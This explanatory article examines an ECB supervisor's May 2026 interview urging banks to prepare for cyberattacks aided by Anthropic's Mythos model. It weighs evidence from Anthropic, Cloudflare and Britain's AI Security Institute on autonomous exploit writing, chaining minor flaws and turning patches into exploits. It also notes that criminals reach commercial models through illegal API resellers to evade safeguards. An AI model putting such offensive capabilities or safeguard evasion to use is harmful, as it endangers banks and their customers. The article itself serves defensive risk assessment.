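# Frank Elderson's May 2026 interview on cyberattacks aided by Anthropic's Mythos

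## The interview and the background to it

On 13 May 2026 Frank Elderson, Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), urged euro area banks to prepare at once for cyberattacks aided by artificial intelligence. He was answering a question about Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos), a model that the American AI company Anthropic had announced five weeks earlier. Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Elderson called the model a game-changer in cybersecurity. He told banks to fix even minor flaws right away and said that their lack of access to Mythos did not excuse them from acting.

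The interview appeared in the *Supervision Newsletter*, which the ECB publishes for the banking industry, under the title *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026). As the headline suggests, cybersecurity was not its main subject. Mythos comes up in the last of eight questions, and the answer is a little over 500 words long. Reuters reported that answer the same day, and outlets as far away as Hong Kong printed the report, which left out most of Elderson's reasons and the limits he put on his advice.

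### Elderson, the ECB and its newsletter

The ECB sets interest rates for the euro area. Since 2014 it has also supervised the area's banks, checking whether each bank has enough capital, manages its risks and can keep running when something breaks. The Supervisory Board plans and carries out this supervision. According to the ECB's *Supervisory Board*, it meets every three weeks and consists of a chair (Claudia Buch), a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and the national supervisors of 21 countries. The board sends draft decisions to the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, and they take effect unless the Council objects.

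The vice-chair always comes from the ECB's Executive Board, the small group that runs the bank from day to day, so Elderson sits on both boards. He has held the post since February 2021. Parliament approved a second term by 434 votes to 169, with 44 abstentions, according to *European Central Bank*, the European Parliament's file on the appointment. The Council of the European Union confirmed it on 17 February 2026, and the ECB (2026) announced that Elderson would stay until 14 December 2028. In his statement that day, he had already named cyber threats among the challenges ahead, alongside geopolitics and the climate and nature crises. He was one member of a board that decides collectively, and he did not present his answer on Mythos in May as the board's decision.

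The ECB directly supervises only the banks it classes as significant institutions, 112 according to its *List of supervised banks*. National authorities directly supervise the others, and the ECB does so indirectly. Most of these smaller banks have assets of no more than €30 billion, according to the ECB, but size is not the only criterion. In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, the ECB (2018) listed others, such as significant cross-border business, a request for help from the European Stability Mechanism (the euro area's rescue fund) or a place among the three most significant banks in a country. The ECB can also take over direct supervision of a bank that meets none of the criteria if it thinks consistent supervision requires it. Elderson did not make these distinctions in the May interview, where he spoke of "euro area banks".

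The *Supervision Newsletter* has come out four times a year since November 2016, according to the ECB's *Previous Supervision Newsletters*. The ECB's *Privacy statement for the Supervision Newsletter* gives its purpose as summarising supervisory issues of interest to banks and the wider financial sector. The ECB posts it online and emails it to subscribers, and uses it to explain policy, not to impose obligations. For this interview, the ECB put the questions to a member of its own Executive Board, so the published text is a more considered statement than a passing remark to a reporter, but nobody pressed him on his answers.

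### Flaws, patches and resilience

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that an attacker can use. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Union regulation on banks' IT and cyber risk, defines the term broadly to include weaknesses in an asset, system, process or control. Examples include a programming error, a badly configured firewall and a sloppy procedure for resetting passwords.

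An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to get into a system, alter it or disrupt it. Many flaws never lead to one. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical post that accompanied Anthropic's announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that much software uses to process video. An attacker could use the flaw to write a few bytes of data where they did not belong and crash the program. The researchers thought it would be hard to do anything worse with it. Security teams have traditionally used this sort of reasoning to rank flaws, and left the lowest-ranked ones for later.

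A bank that ranks flaws by scoring each one separately can miss a serious attack that chains several minor ones together. For example, the first flaw might give an attacker limited access to a machine, and the next might turn that into full control.

A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Releasing a patch puts users who haven't installed it in more danger, because an attacker can find the vulnerability by comparing the program before and after the change. This risk matters for one of Elderson's three claims about Mythos. Security researchers call a vulnerability an N-day when it is publicly known but many users have yet to patch it.

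The better-known term is zero-day. The *Rarangi kupu Glossary* from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre defines it as a software vulnerability for which no patch exists. Anthropic uses the word for flaws that the software's developers did not know about. Once someone reports a flaw to the developer, it is no longer a zero-day in Anthropic's sense, but it remains one in the glossary's sense until a patch exists. The glossary's definition is more useful to a bank, which needs to know whether there is a patch to install.

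Operational resilience is a bank's ability to keep its critical services running through a disruption and to recover from it. The standard definition is in *Operational resilience* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors. The committee gives payments, the safekeeping of securities and some kinds of lending and deposit-taking as examples of functions whose failure would hurt the wider economy. It tells banks to assume that disruptions will happen, and to decide in advance how much disruption they can tolerate under severe but plausible scenarios. Operational resilience differs from financial strength, because a bank with ample capital to absorb losses still cannot pay anyone if its payment system fails. DORA's related term, "digital operational resilience", also covers the technology services that a bank buys from outside.

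### The announcement of Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Most are large technology and security companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, but one is a bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the programme and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It said it did not plan to make Mythos generally available.

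Anthropic said that over the preceding weeks Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Carlini and colleagues, this ability was a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for it.

Anthropic said it restricted the release to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expected that powerful language models would help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compared the models to fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but fuzzers are now a routine part of defence. The researchers were less confident about the short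 term, and wrote that attackers could have the advantage for a time if AI developers released such models carelessly. A limited release would let the maintainers of the most important systems start repairs before comparable models became widely available. Anthropic also wanted time to develop safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them first on a less risky model.

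Six weeks later, and nine days after Elderson's interview, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described the worry more specifically in another Anthropic post, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They were most concerned that Mythos could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then join those blocks into a complete attack. Its ability to find complex flaws troubled them less.

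All this was Anthropic's account of its own product, and outsiders could check little of it at first. Anthropic withheld details of the flaws Mythos had found because over 99% of them were still unpatched in April. Some outside support came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its own tests showed a step up over earlier models.

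### What Elderson said about Mythos

Most of the interview is about other subjects. Elderson argued that European banks are held back by a market still divided along national lines, where around 80% of bank loans to households and firms are domestic, and not by supervision. He described the ECB's efforts to lighten its own procedures through quicker approvals, shorter inspection reports, and fewer, clearer guides. He also answered banks' complaints that capital requirements count some risks twice, and discussed their growing exposure to private credit (loans by investment funds and other non-bank lenders).

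Two of these earlier answers bear on the last one. In his first answer, Elderson said that banks must be resilient "in every material aspect", including operational resilience. In his fourth, he distinguished binding obligations, which come from legislation, from supervisory expectations, which he called a starting point for dialogue with banks. When he told banks four questions later what they must do about Mythos, a bank reading the interview would have had reason to ask whether this was an obligation or an expectation.

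The question was what Elderson, as a supervisor, thought of Mythos and how he expected it to affect banks' operational resilience. He began with resilience. Banks face more frequent and more sophisticated cyberattacks, he said, and to withstand them they need both strong finances and the ability to keep serving their clients.

He then turned to the model. "On the basis of our current understanding", he said, Mythos was no incremental improvement but a game-changer, and he gave three reasons:

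- It can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, at a speed and scale far beyond anything seen before.
- It can quickly combine seemingly minor vulnerabilities into serious attacks, work that previously took teams of experts several days.
- It can work backwards from a patch to the flaw behind it and attack that flaw within hours, or faster, where the same job used to take weeks.

Elderson opened with a hedge, probably because he was relying on what Anthropic and others had published. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, had said earlier in May that the ECB was studying defences against Mythos-guided attacks but was at a disadvantage because it lacked access to the model. Elderson's three reasons also closely follow Anthropic's own description.

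Elderson said that tools like Mythos are valuable for improving IT when used responsibly, but that people with malicious intent could use them too.

Elderson called the situation urgent and said it was not a distant scenario. He did not know how long it would be before such capabilities became more widely accessible, but thought the period was likely to be short, "maybe even very short". He also did not expect Mythos to be the last such model. More capable ones might follow in quick succession, and banks would need to be able to cope with those too.

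Euro-area banks had no access to Mythos, which Elderson said had gone only to a limited number of organisations in the United States. He said this lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" and made it more critical for banks to act. He did not explain why, but the most likely reason is that banks without Mythos can't use it to find their own weaknesses before an attacker with a similar tool does, so they have to make up the difference by other means in the same amount of time.

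He qualified this by saying that whatever banks do about the effect of AI models on their digital operational resilience has to be "bank-specific, risk-based and in line with DORA". Under DORA's proportionality principle, a bank takes into account its size, overall risk profile and the complexity of its business when it applies the rules on IT risk, so a regional savings bank need not copy a global bank's programme.

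His requests to banks come after that, and there are four:

- Redouble the search for vulnerabilities, minor ones included, using the AI tools already available.
- Change the approach to patching. Banks should treat flaws "once thought minor", which they used to leave for longer maintenance cycles, as urgent and fix them right away.
- Update operational resilience plans to allow for a higher probability of severe disruption, since attackers may also hit other critical infrastructure on which banks rely.
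- Learn from others. He named the EU and national cybersecurity authorities as a key source, with CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, as an example. He also suggested watching how other banks shift their priorities, especially banks that do have Mythos.

The second request seems to conflict with the qualification just before it. A risk-based approach normally means fixing the worst problems first and leaving some others for later, whereas "fixed right away" sounds like a rule without exceptions. The two are consistent if Elderson meant that banks should reassess their flaws now that chaining has become quick, and give higher priority to those they had wrongly dismissed. The phrase "once thought minor" suggests this reading, but he did not say so outright, and a bank's head of security could reasonably have understood him in the stricter sense.

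He said ECB supervisors were in contact with other authorities and the industry to get a picture of cybersecurity across the whole banking system, and would pass on good practices where they could. He did not set a deadline, say how many days "right away" meant, or mention a penalty.

### What Reuters carried

Readers might easily have missed the answer about Mythos. The ECB began its own summary of the May issue with fragmentation and put its "urgent cybersecurity concerns" last. *ECB* (2026), a two-sentence notice that the law firm CMS posted the same day, covered the articles on fast-track procedures and the capital framework but did not mention Mythos.

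By contrast, the Reuters reporters, Burger and Becker, wrote about 300 words on the Mythos answer and nothing on the other seven. The American trade magazine *Insurance Journal* and The Standard in Hong Kong ran their text. Aaj TV in Pakistan ran a shorter version, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Most readers outside banking supervision probably saw only one of these versions, and both leave out much of Elderson's answer.

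| Point in Elderson's answer | Burger and Becker | Aaj TV |
|---|---|---|
| Strong finances are not enough | Absent | Absent |
| Mythos is a game-changer, for three reasons | Absent | Absent |
| Such tools are valuable when used responsibly | Absent | Absent |
| The time before wider access is probably short | Absent | Absent |
| More capable models may follow quickly | Quoted | Quoted |
| Euro-area banks have no access | Reported | Reported |
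| Lack of access is no excuse for inaction | Quoted | Quoted |
| Action should be bank-specific, risk-based and in line with DORA | Absent | Absent |
| Search for flaws with existing AI tools | Absent | Absent |
| Fix minor flaws right away | Paraphrased, with contractors added | Absent |
| Update resilience plans | Absent | Absent |
| Learn from cyber authorities and other banks | Absent | Absent |

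Burger and Becker had to shorten the interview for Reuters, but they quoted Elderson accurately. They also added context. Large American banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, they wrote, and Japan's three largest banks were likely to get clearance to start work with the model in about two weeks. They also cited an April Reuters report that ECB supervisors would question banks about their preparedness. These additions shift the story's emphasis, however. Five of its eleven short paragraphs are about who has Mythos and who does not, which Elderson covered in a few sentences before telling banks what they could do without it. Readers of the story learn that European banks are at a disadvantage and must hurry, but not that Elderson thought they could start with the AI tools they already had.

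Losing the qualification about DORA did more harm than losing the word "game-changer". Without that qualification, the line about minor flaws reads as an instruction to every bank in the euro area, regardless of its size or the flaw. In the ECB text, the line is advice that each bank has to adapt to its own risks under DORA, which already binds it.

The Reuters version includes one detail that is not in the original. Burger and Becker wrote that banks "and the contractors they rely on" need to fix minor vulnerabilities quickly, but Elderson demanded patching only from banks. He also mentioned "other critical infrastructure", a broader category than contractors, but he asked banks to plan for the possibility of a successful attack on it and did not ask its operators to patch anything.

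## Three things Elderson said Mythos could do

Elderson said Mythos could find and exploit flaws unaided, combine minor flaws, and work back from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Most of his advice to banks follows from these three abilities. For instance, minor flaws would be much less urgent if combining them still took a team of experts several days.

The ECB could not try Mythos itself. Most of what outsiders knew about the model came from two documents Anthropic released alongside its announcement in April: the technical post by Carlini and colleagues and a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. The main independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Banco de España, Spain's central bank, was warier than Elderson. In *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), part of its spring report on financial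 stability, it wrote that nobody had yet fully and independently validated the model's abilities, and that Anthropic might have made its disclosures partly to position itself in a competitive market.

### Finding and exploiting flaws unaided

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit that takes advantage of it. Fuzzers have long helped find flaws by making programs crash, but a specialist then had to work out whether an attacker could use the crash, and write the exploit by hand. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos took hours to write exploits that expert penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, said would have taken them weeks.

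The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and gave Mythos a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to test its guesses. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote up the flaw with a demonstration. The researchers ran many copies at once and pointed each at a different file, so that the copies would not find the same flaw hundreds of times. They started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. At the end, another copy of Mythos read each report and filtered out the trivial ones.

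This was cheap by the standards of security research. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, although the researchers pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, the video library, cost roughly $10,000.

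The clearest case of Mythos doing both jobs involved FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos spent several hours going through hundreds of the system's files, found a flaw that people had overlooked for 17 years, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of a server running a particular file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues say no human took part after the initial request. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

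Elderson's word "autonomously" fits that case well, but not every result in the post. People chose the targets, built the set-up and checked the most serious findings. In the most alarming browser attacks, Mythos found the flaws and built the first stages alone, and then researchers worked with it to make the attacks more severe. One result was a web page that let an attacker tamper with the core of a visitor's operating system. But some users needed very little skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos in the evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

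Anthropic also compared Mythos with its earlier models. In one test, it ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from one (a basic crash) to five (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos reached level five on ten fully patched targets.

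The gap was wider in a Firefox test described in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic gave the models 50 groups of crashes in the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages, and asked them to build an exploit that could read a secret file. Each model had five tries per group, or 250 in all. Mythos succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. In an earlier version of the experiment, Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

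*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, soon objected that 250 runs were very few, since a fuzzer does that many in a millisecond. It also pointed out that Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The comparison with fuzzers is mistaken, because Mythos started from known crashes and had to build exploits from them, which fuzzers do not do. The point about the sandbox is correct, and Anthropic had disclosed the removal. The 181 exploits would not, on their own, have taken over a Firefox user's computer.

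According to the system card, almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, both since patched, so Mythos had not found 181 different ways in. When Anthropic reran the test without those two bugs, Mythos still did better than the earlier models. Overall, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and only unreliably.

The technology news site The Next Web wrote in *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* that Mythos had produced working exploits on its first attempt more than 83% of the time, but gave no source. The figure most likely comes from CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks on which, according to the system card, Mythos scored 0.83 with one try at each. CyberGym gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks it to reproduce the flaw. The research group Epoch AI explained in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*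 (2026) that this means making the program crash, so the score does not measure how often Mythos could break into a bank's systems. Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, much closer to Mythos than in the Firefox test.

AISI ran its own exercises, so they are more useful for checking Anthropic's account. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI found that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI's follow-up in May, reported that Mythos succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in one of AISI's test collections. AISI estimated that each would take a human expert at least eight hours. It acknowledged that six tasks are not many, and it had few human timings for them. Still, Elderson had good grounds for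 saying that Mythos could exploit weaknesses without help.

The scale of Mythos's discoveries is harder to judge. Carlini and colleagues estimated in April that they had over a thousand critical flaws still to report, and thousands more in the next category down. They based this on 198 of the model's reports that human experts had reviewed. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and were within one level of it in 98%. The estimate holds only if the 198 were typical, and they may not have been, because Anthropic sent its most serious findings to the reviewers first.

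Of the findings that reviewers had checked by May, 90.6% (1,587) were real and 62.4% (1,094) were of high or critical severity, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by longform.social. Anthropic's partners had meanwhile searched their own software. In a progress report on Project Glasswing, Anthropic said they had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws after one month, and that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

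In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" in the data. Almost none of the flaws had a patch, and Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic answers that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. To compensate for the secrecy, Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some of their reports, so that they could later prove they had held those files in April. They conceded that the fingerprints could not be used to prove what the files contained.

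The backlog lasted well beyond the spring. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers, who had fixed 202 of them. Anthropic blamed the time that human reviewers need to check each finding. That is believable, but it also means the largest totals include many findings nobody has checked. In the glossary to its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) defines "candidates" as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that its models produced, before any review.

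Increased spending may also explain part of the recent rise in reported software flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws made public by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing had just put up to $100 million of free usage into looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before.

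Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws was uncertain. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, and found Mythos around seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. In finding flaws, it thought the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Elderson's claim of a speed and scale "far beyond what we have seen before" covered both tasks, but the evidence supports it much better for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

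### Combining minor flaws into serious attacks

Modern systems have several layers of defence, so a single flaw often gains an attacker very little. On a computer running Linux, for example, one flaw might let an intruder read memory that should be off limits, and another might let the intruder change it. The system stores things in unpredictable places, so being able to change memory is of little use without being able to see where they are. An intruder with both flaws can find the right place first and then change what is stored there.

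Building such a chain takes skill. It also takes patience, because many combinations fail. Carlini and colleagues thought the patience might matter more than people had realised. Some defences work mainly by making an attack tedious, and a model can get through tedious steps quickly. The researchers expected those defences to weaken, while defences that create hard barriers would stay important.

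Anthropic reported nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos had chained two, three or four flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also described a browser attack that chained four flaws. Anthropic chose these examples itself, and outsiders could check few of them in April.

In all of Mythos's successful attacks on Linux, the attacker already had an account on the machine. Mythos also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it could not turn any into a working attack, because Linux's layered defences stopped it. It also failed to build a complete exploit for a flaw in the kind of software that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems separate.

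Anthropic's Linux examples only partly support Elderson's phrase "seemingly minor" flaws, because a flaw that is useless alone can still have a high severity rating. Better evidence came a few days after the interview from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company in Project Glasswing. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare* that the company had used Mythos on more than 50 collections of its own and open-source code. Other leading models that Cloudflare ran in the same way found a fair number of the same bugs and described them well, but stopped before combining them. Mythos took low-severity bugs that would normally have sat in a backlog and combined them into a single, more severe exploit.

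Cloudflare got Mythos from Anthropic, so it was not a neutral party. But unlike Anthropic's examples, Cloudflare's tests used code the company knew and compared Mythos with competing models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and another of Anthropic's partners, had also seen Mythos chain low-severity bugs, according to Epoch AI.

An attacker can also chain weaknesses across a network, getting into one machine and using what is there to reach the next. AISI built a simulated company network to measure this. The exercise, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model started with access to the network and could process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes.

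Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed AISI's Cooling Tower test, a shorter exercise that Help Net Security, in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, described as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

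In its May follow-up, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI later explained that AISI's first results came from an early version, and that the organisations in Project Glasswing had received the stronger one. The April results therefore understated the abilities of the model Elderson was talking about. They may also have understated them because Mythos was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

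AISI acknowledged that a bank would be a harder target than its test networks, which had no staff watching for intruders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalize a model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic's system card reports similar results from unnamed outside testers. In their tests, Mythos completed a company-network attack that would take an expert over ten hours, but found no new way out of a properly configured and up-to-date sandbox.

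The evidence also only loosely supports Elderson's comparison with human experts. He said such attacks had previously required teams of experts working for several days. AISI's estimate of 20 hours is about two and a half working days, and AISI did not mention a team. Chains like the browser attacks may well have needed a team, but Anthropic gave no timings for people doing the same work.

### Working back from a patch

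Comparing a program before and after a patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, but the attacker still has to work out what was wrong and write an exploit. This is easier when the source code is public, as it is for Linux and Firefox. For Windows, the attacker has only the machine code and must first reconstruct what it does.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that turning a patch into an exploit had historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, noted that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks in 2023. They also cited a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Because these figures measure how long defenders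 had in practice rather than how many hours anybody worked, comparing them with an AI model's running time somewhat exaggerates the difference.

When Elderson spoke, the direct evidence came from an experiment in Anthropic's April post. The researchers gave Mythos a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, combining it with other flaws where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The post details two of them, both completed without human help after the first prompt. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

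That is roughly the "matter of hours" in Elderson's claim, but the experiment had weaknesses. Patches for the two flaws in the detailed examples had been available for over a year, so Mythos could have learned about the flaws in training. In a few cases it referred to exploit guides that others had published. Carlini and colleagues doubted that memory explained the results, because Mythos had written equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws. The two examples also needed a permission that administrators switch off on most well-secured machines.

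Some outside support came nine days after the interview, when Cheng and colleagues reported results on ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model receives the vulnerable program together with the patch, and has to build an exploit. Mythos gained full control of the V8 program for 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model gained full control for any, and it did so for two. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but the researchers who built the benchmark checked the results. They did not time the attempts against a human's, so the results support the claim that Mythos could do the work but don't show how much faster it was.

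Anthropic measured the speed in June. Xiao and colleagues chose 18 patches for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows. They gave Mythos public material but no internet access, and let it try each patch three times. The Windows patches came out after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized them.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches in the test | 18 | 21 |
| Source code available to the model | Yes | No |
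| Patches from which Mythos produced a crash | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about twelve hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model newer than those in the April tests, wrote two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

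These results support Elderson's "hours, or even faster", but not The Next Web's version, in which AI exploits flaws within minutes of a fix. Mythos produced its first crashes within minutes, but its fastest exploit took most of an hour. Xiao and colleagues noted that an attacker with an exploit still has to find targets, deliver it and avoid detection. Their Firefox test left out most of the browser, and their Windows flaws were useful only to someone who could already run programs on the machine.

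### Which claim had the best support in May

At the end of May 2026, the best-supported claim was that Mythos could combine flaws into serious attacks. Anthropic had working examples, Cloudflare had seen Mythos do it in Cloudflare's own code while other models fell short, and AISI had watched it carry an attack through 32 steps. There was also solid evidence that Mythos could exploit flaws, but the evidence that it could find them depended on counts from Anthropic and its partners, and nobody could separate the model's skill from the extra money spent on the search. The claim about patches had the weakest support on the day of the interview because it rested on Anthropic's work with old Linux flaws. Tests in June made it the most precisely measured of the three, though Anthropic ran those tests itself.

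In the ECB interview, Elderson hedged his overall verdict on Mythos with the words "on the basis of our current understanding". But he then listed the three abilities as facts, and did not mention that nobody was defending the simulated networks Mythos had taken over.

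## How soon attackers would have comparable tools

Elderson's advice was urgent because he forecast that abilities like those of Mythos would probably spread soon and that stronger models might quickly follow. He gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to refute, and he did not say what would count as spreading. It could mean that another company matches Mythos but keeps its model private, that a company releases such a model to the public with safeguards against hacking requests, or that a company publishes one that anybody can download and alter. Criminals might then use such a model to attack banks, or they might attack sooner with something weaker.

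By December 2026, at least one other developer's model had surpassed Mythos's April results in British government tests, and it was in public use with safeguards. Criminals had also used AI to break into banks. However, the best-documented attacks involved cheap, widely available models and ordinary security lapses, so the attackers did not need a model as capable as Mythos.

### When other developers caught up

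The earliest date comes from the ECB. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and three co-authors, 2026), a special feature in the November issue of the ECB's twice-yearly report on risks to the financial system, the *Financial Stability Review* (2026), looked at how AI changes cyberattack and defence. According to EconoTimes' summary, *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the article found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests within four months of its release in April. That puts the date at around August, three months after Elderson's interview.

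Matching Mythos on a simple test is a modest achievement, though. On CyberGym, where a model only has to reproduce a known flaw, Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 was already fairly close to Mythos in April. Similarly, in the ECB data collected on 11 November, only the most advanced models could manage the harder tests. American models generally led, Chinese models tended to catch up within months, and European models improved more slowly.

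The strongest evidence on harder tasks came on 1 December, in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, the small, weakly defended network that Mythos took over in April. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route for an attacker to find, but in Zero Energy a model has to discover its own way in.

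Two OpenAI models did so in every run they finished. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that AISI ran for comparison, failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

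Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The error matters most for judging the result, because getting a first foothold is often a large part of an attacker's work. Still, one of the main doubts about the April tests was that the networks had weak defences, and that objection applies much less to Zero Energy.

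In 2026, OpenAI's models went from complete failure on Zero Energy to complete success in one generation. This does not show that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic, because AISI had not yet tested other companies' leading models on Zero Energy and they cannot be compared directly with the two Astra models. Anthropic also released new models, and on 9 November it announced two more in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The stronger models Elderson expected had arrived less than seven months after his interview.

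### What the public could use

Anthropic had kept Mythos for selected organisations, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with cyber safeguards. It announced the model in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI thought its own results supported the rating. A model able to take over a fairly well-protected simulated network was therefore on general sale about six months after the interview, although customers did not get the version AISI tested.

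How much protection the safeguards give therefore matters, but Zero Energy cannot show this. AISI said its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Thesis9 likewise noted that the test does not show that someone with the public version could use it to break into a real company.

Despite the safeguards, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend themselves, wanted them to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's results, Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

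Safeguards matter less when users can download a model and run it on their own machines, because they can then modify it and no company sees what they ask. Wendelborn and colleagues noted that Chinese developers often allow this and generally charge much less than American developers, who usually make customers go through the vendor to use their models. If Chinese models reached Mythos's level on simple tests in August but still fell short on the hard ones in November, attackers could get some of what Mythos offered within months, but probably not its most worrying abilities. AISI's December results don't show how far behind the downloadable models were, because AISI tested only OpenAI's models.

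Criminals can also get round the safeguards by using resellers. In November the NCSC reported that attackers were using cheap, capable open models "or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. A company that blocks a suspicious customer may therefore still serve that person through somebody else's account.

### Attacks on banks and other real targets

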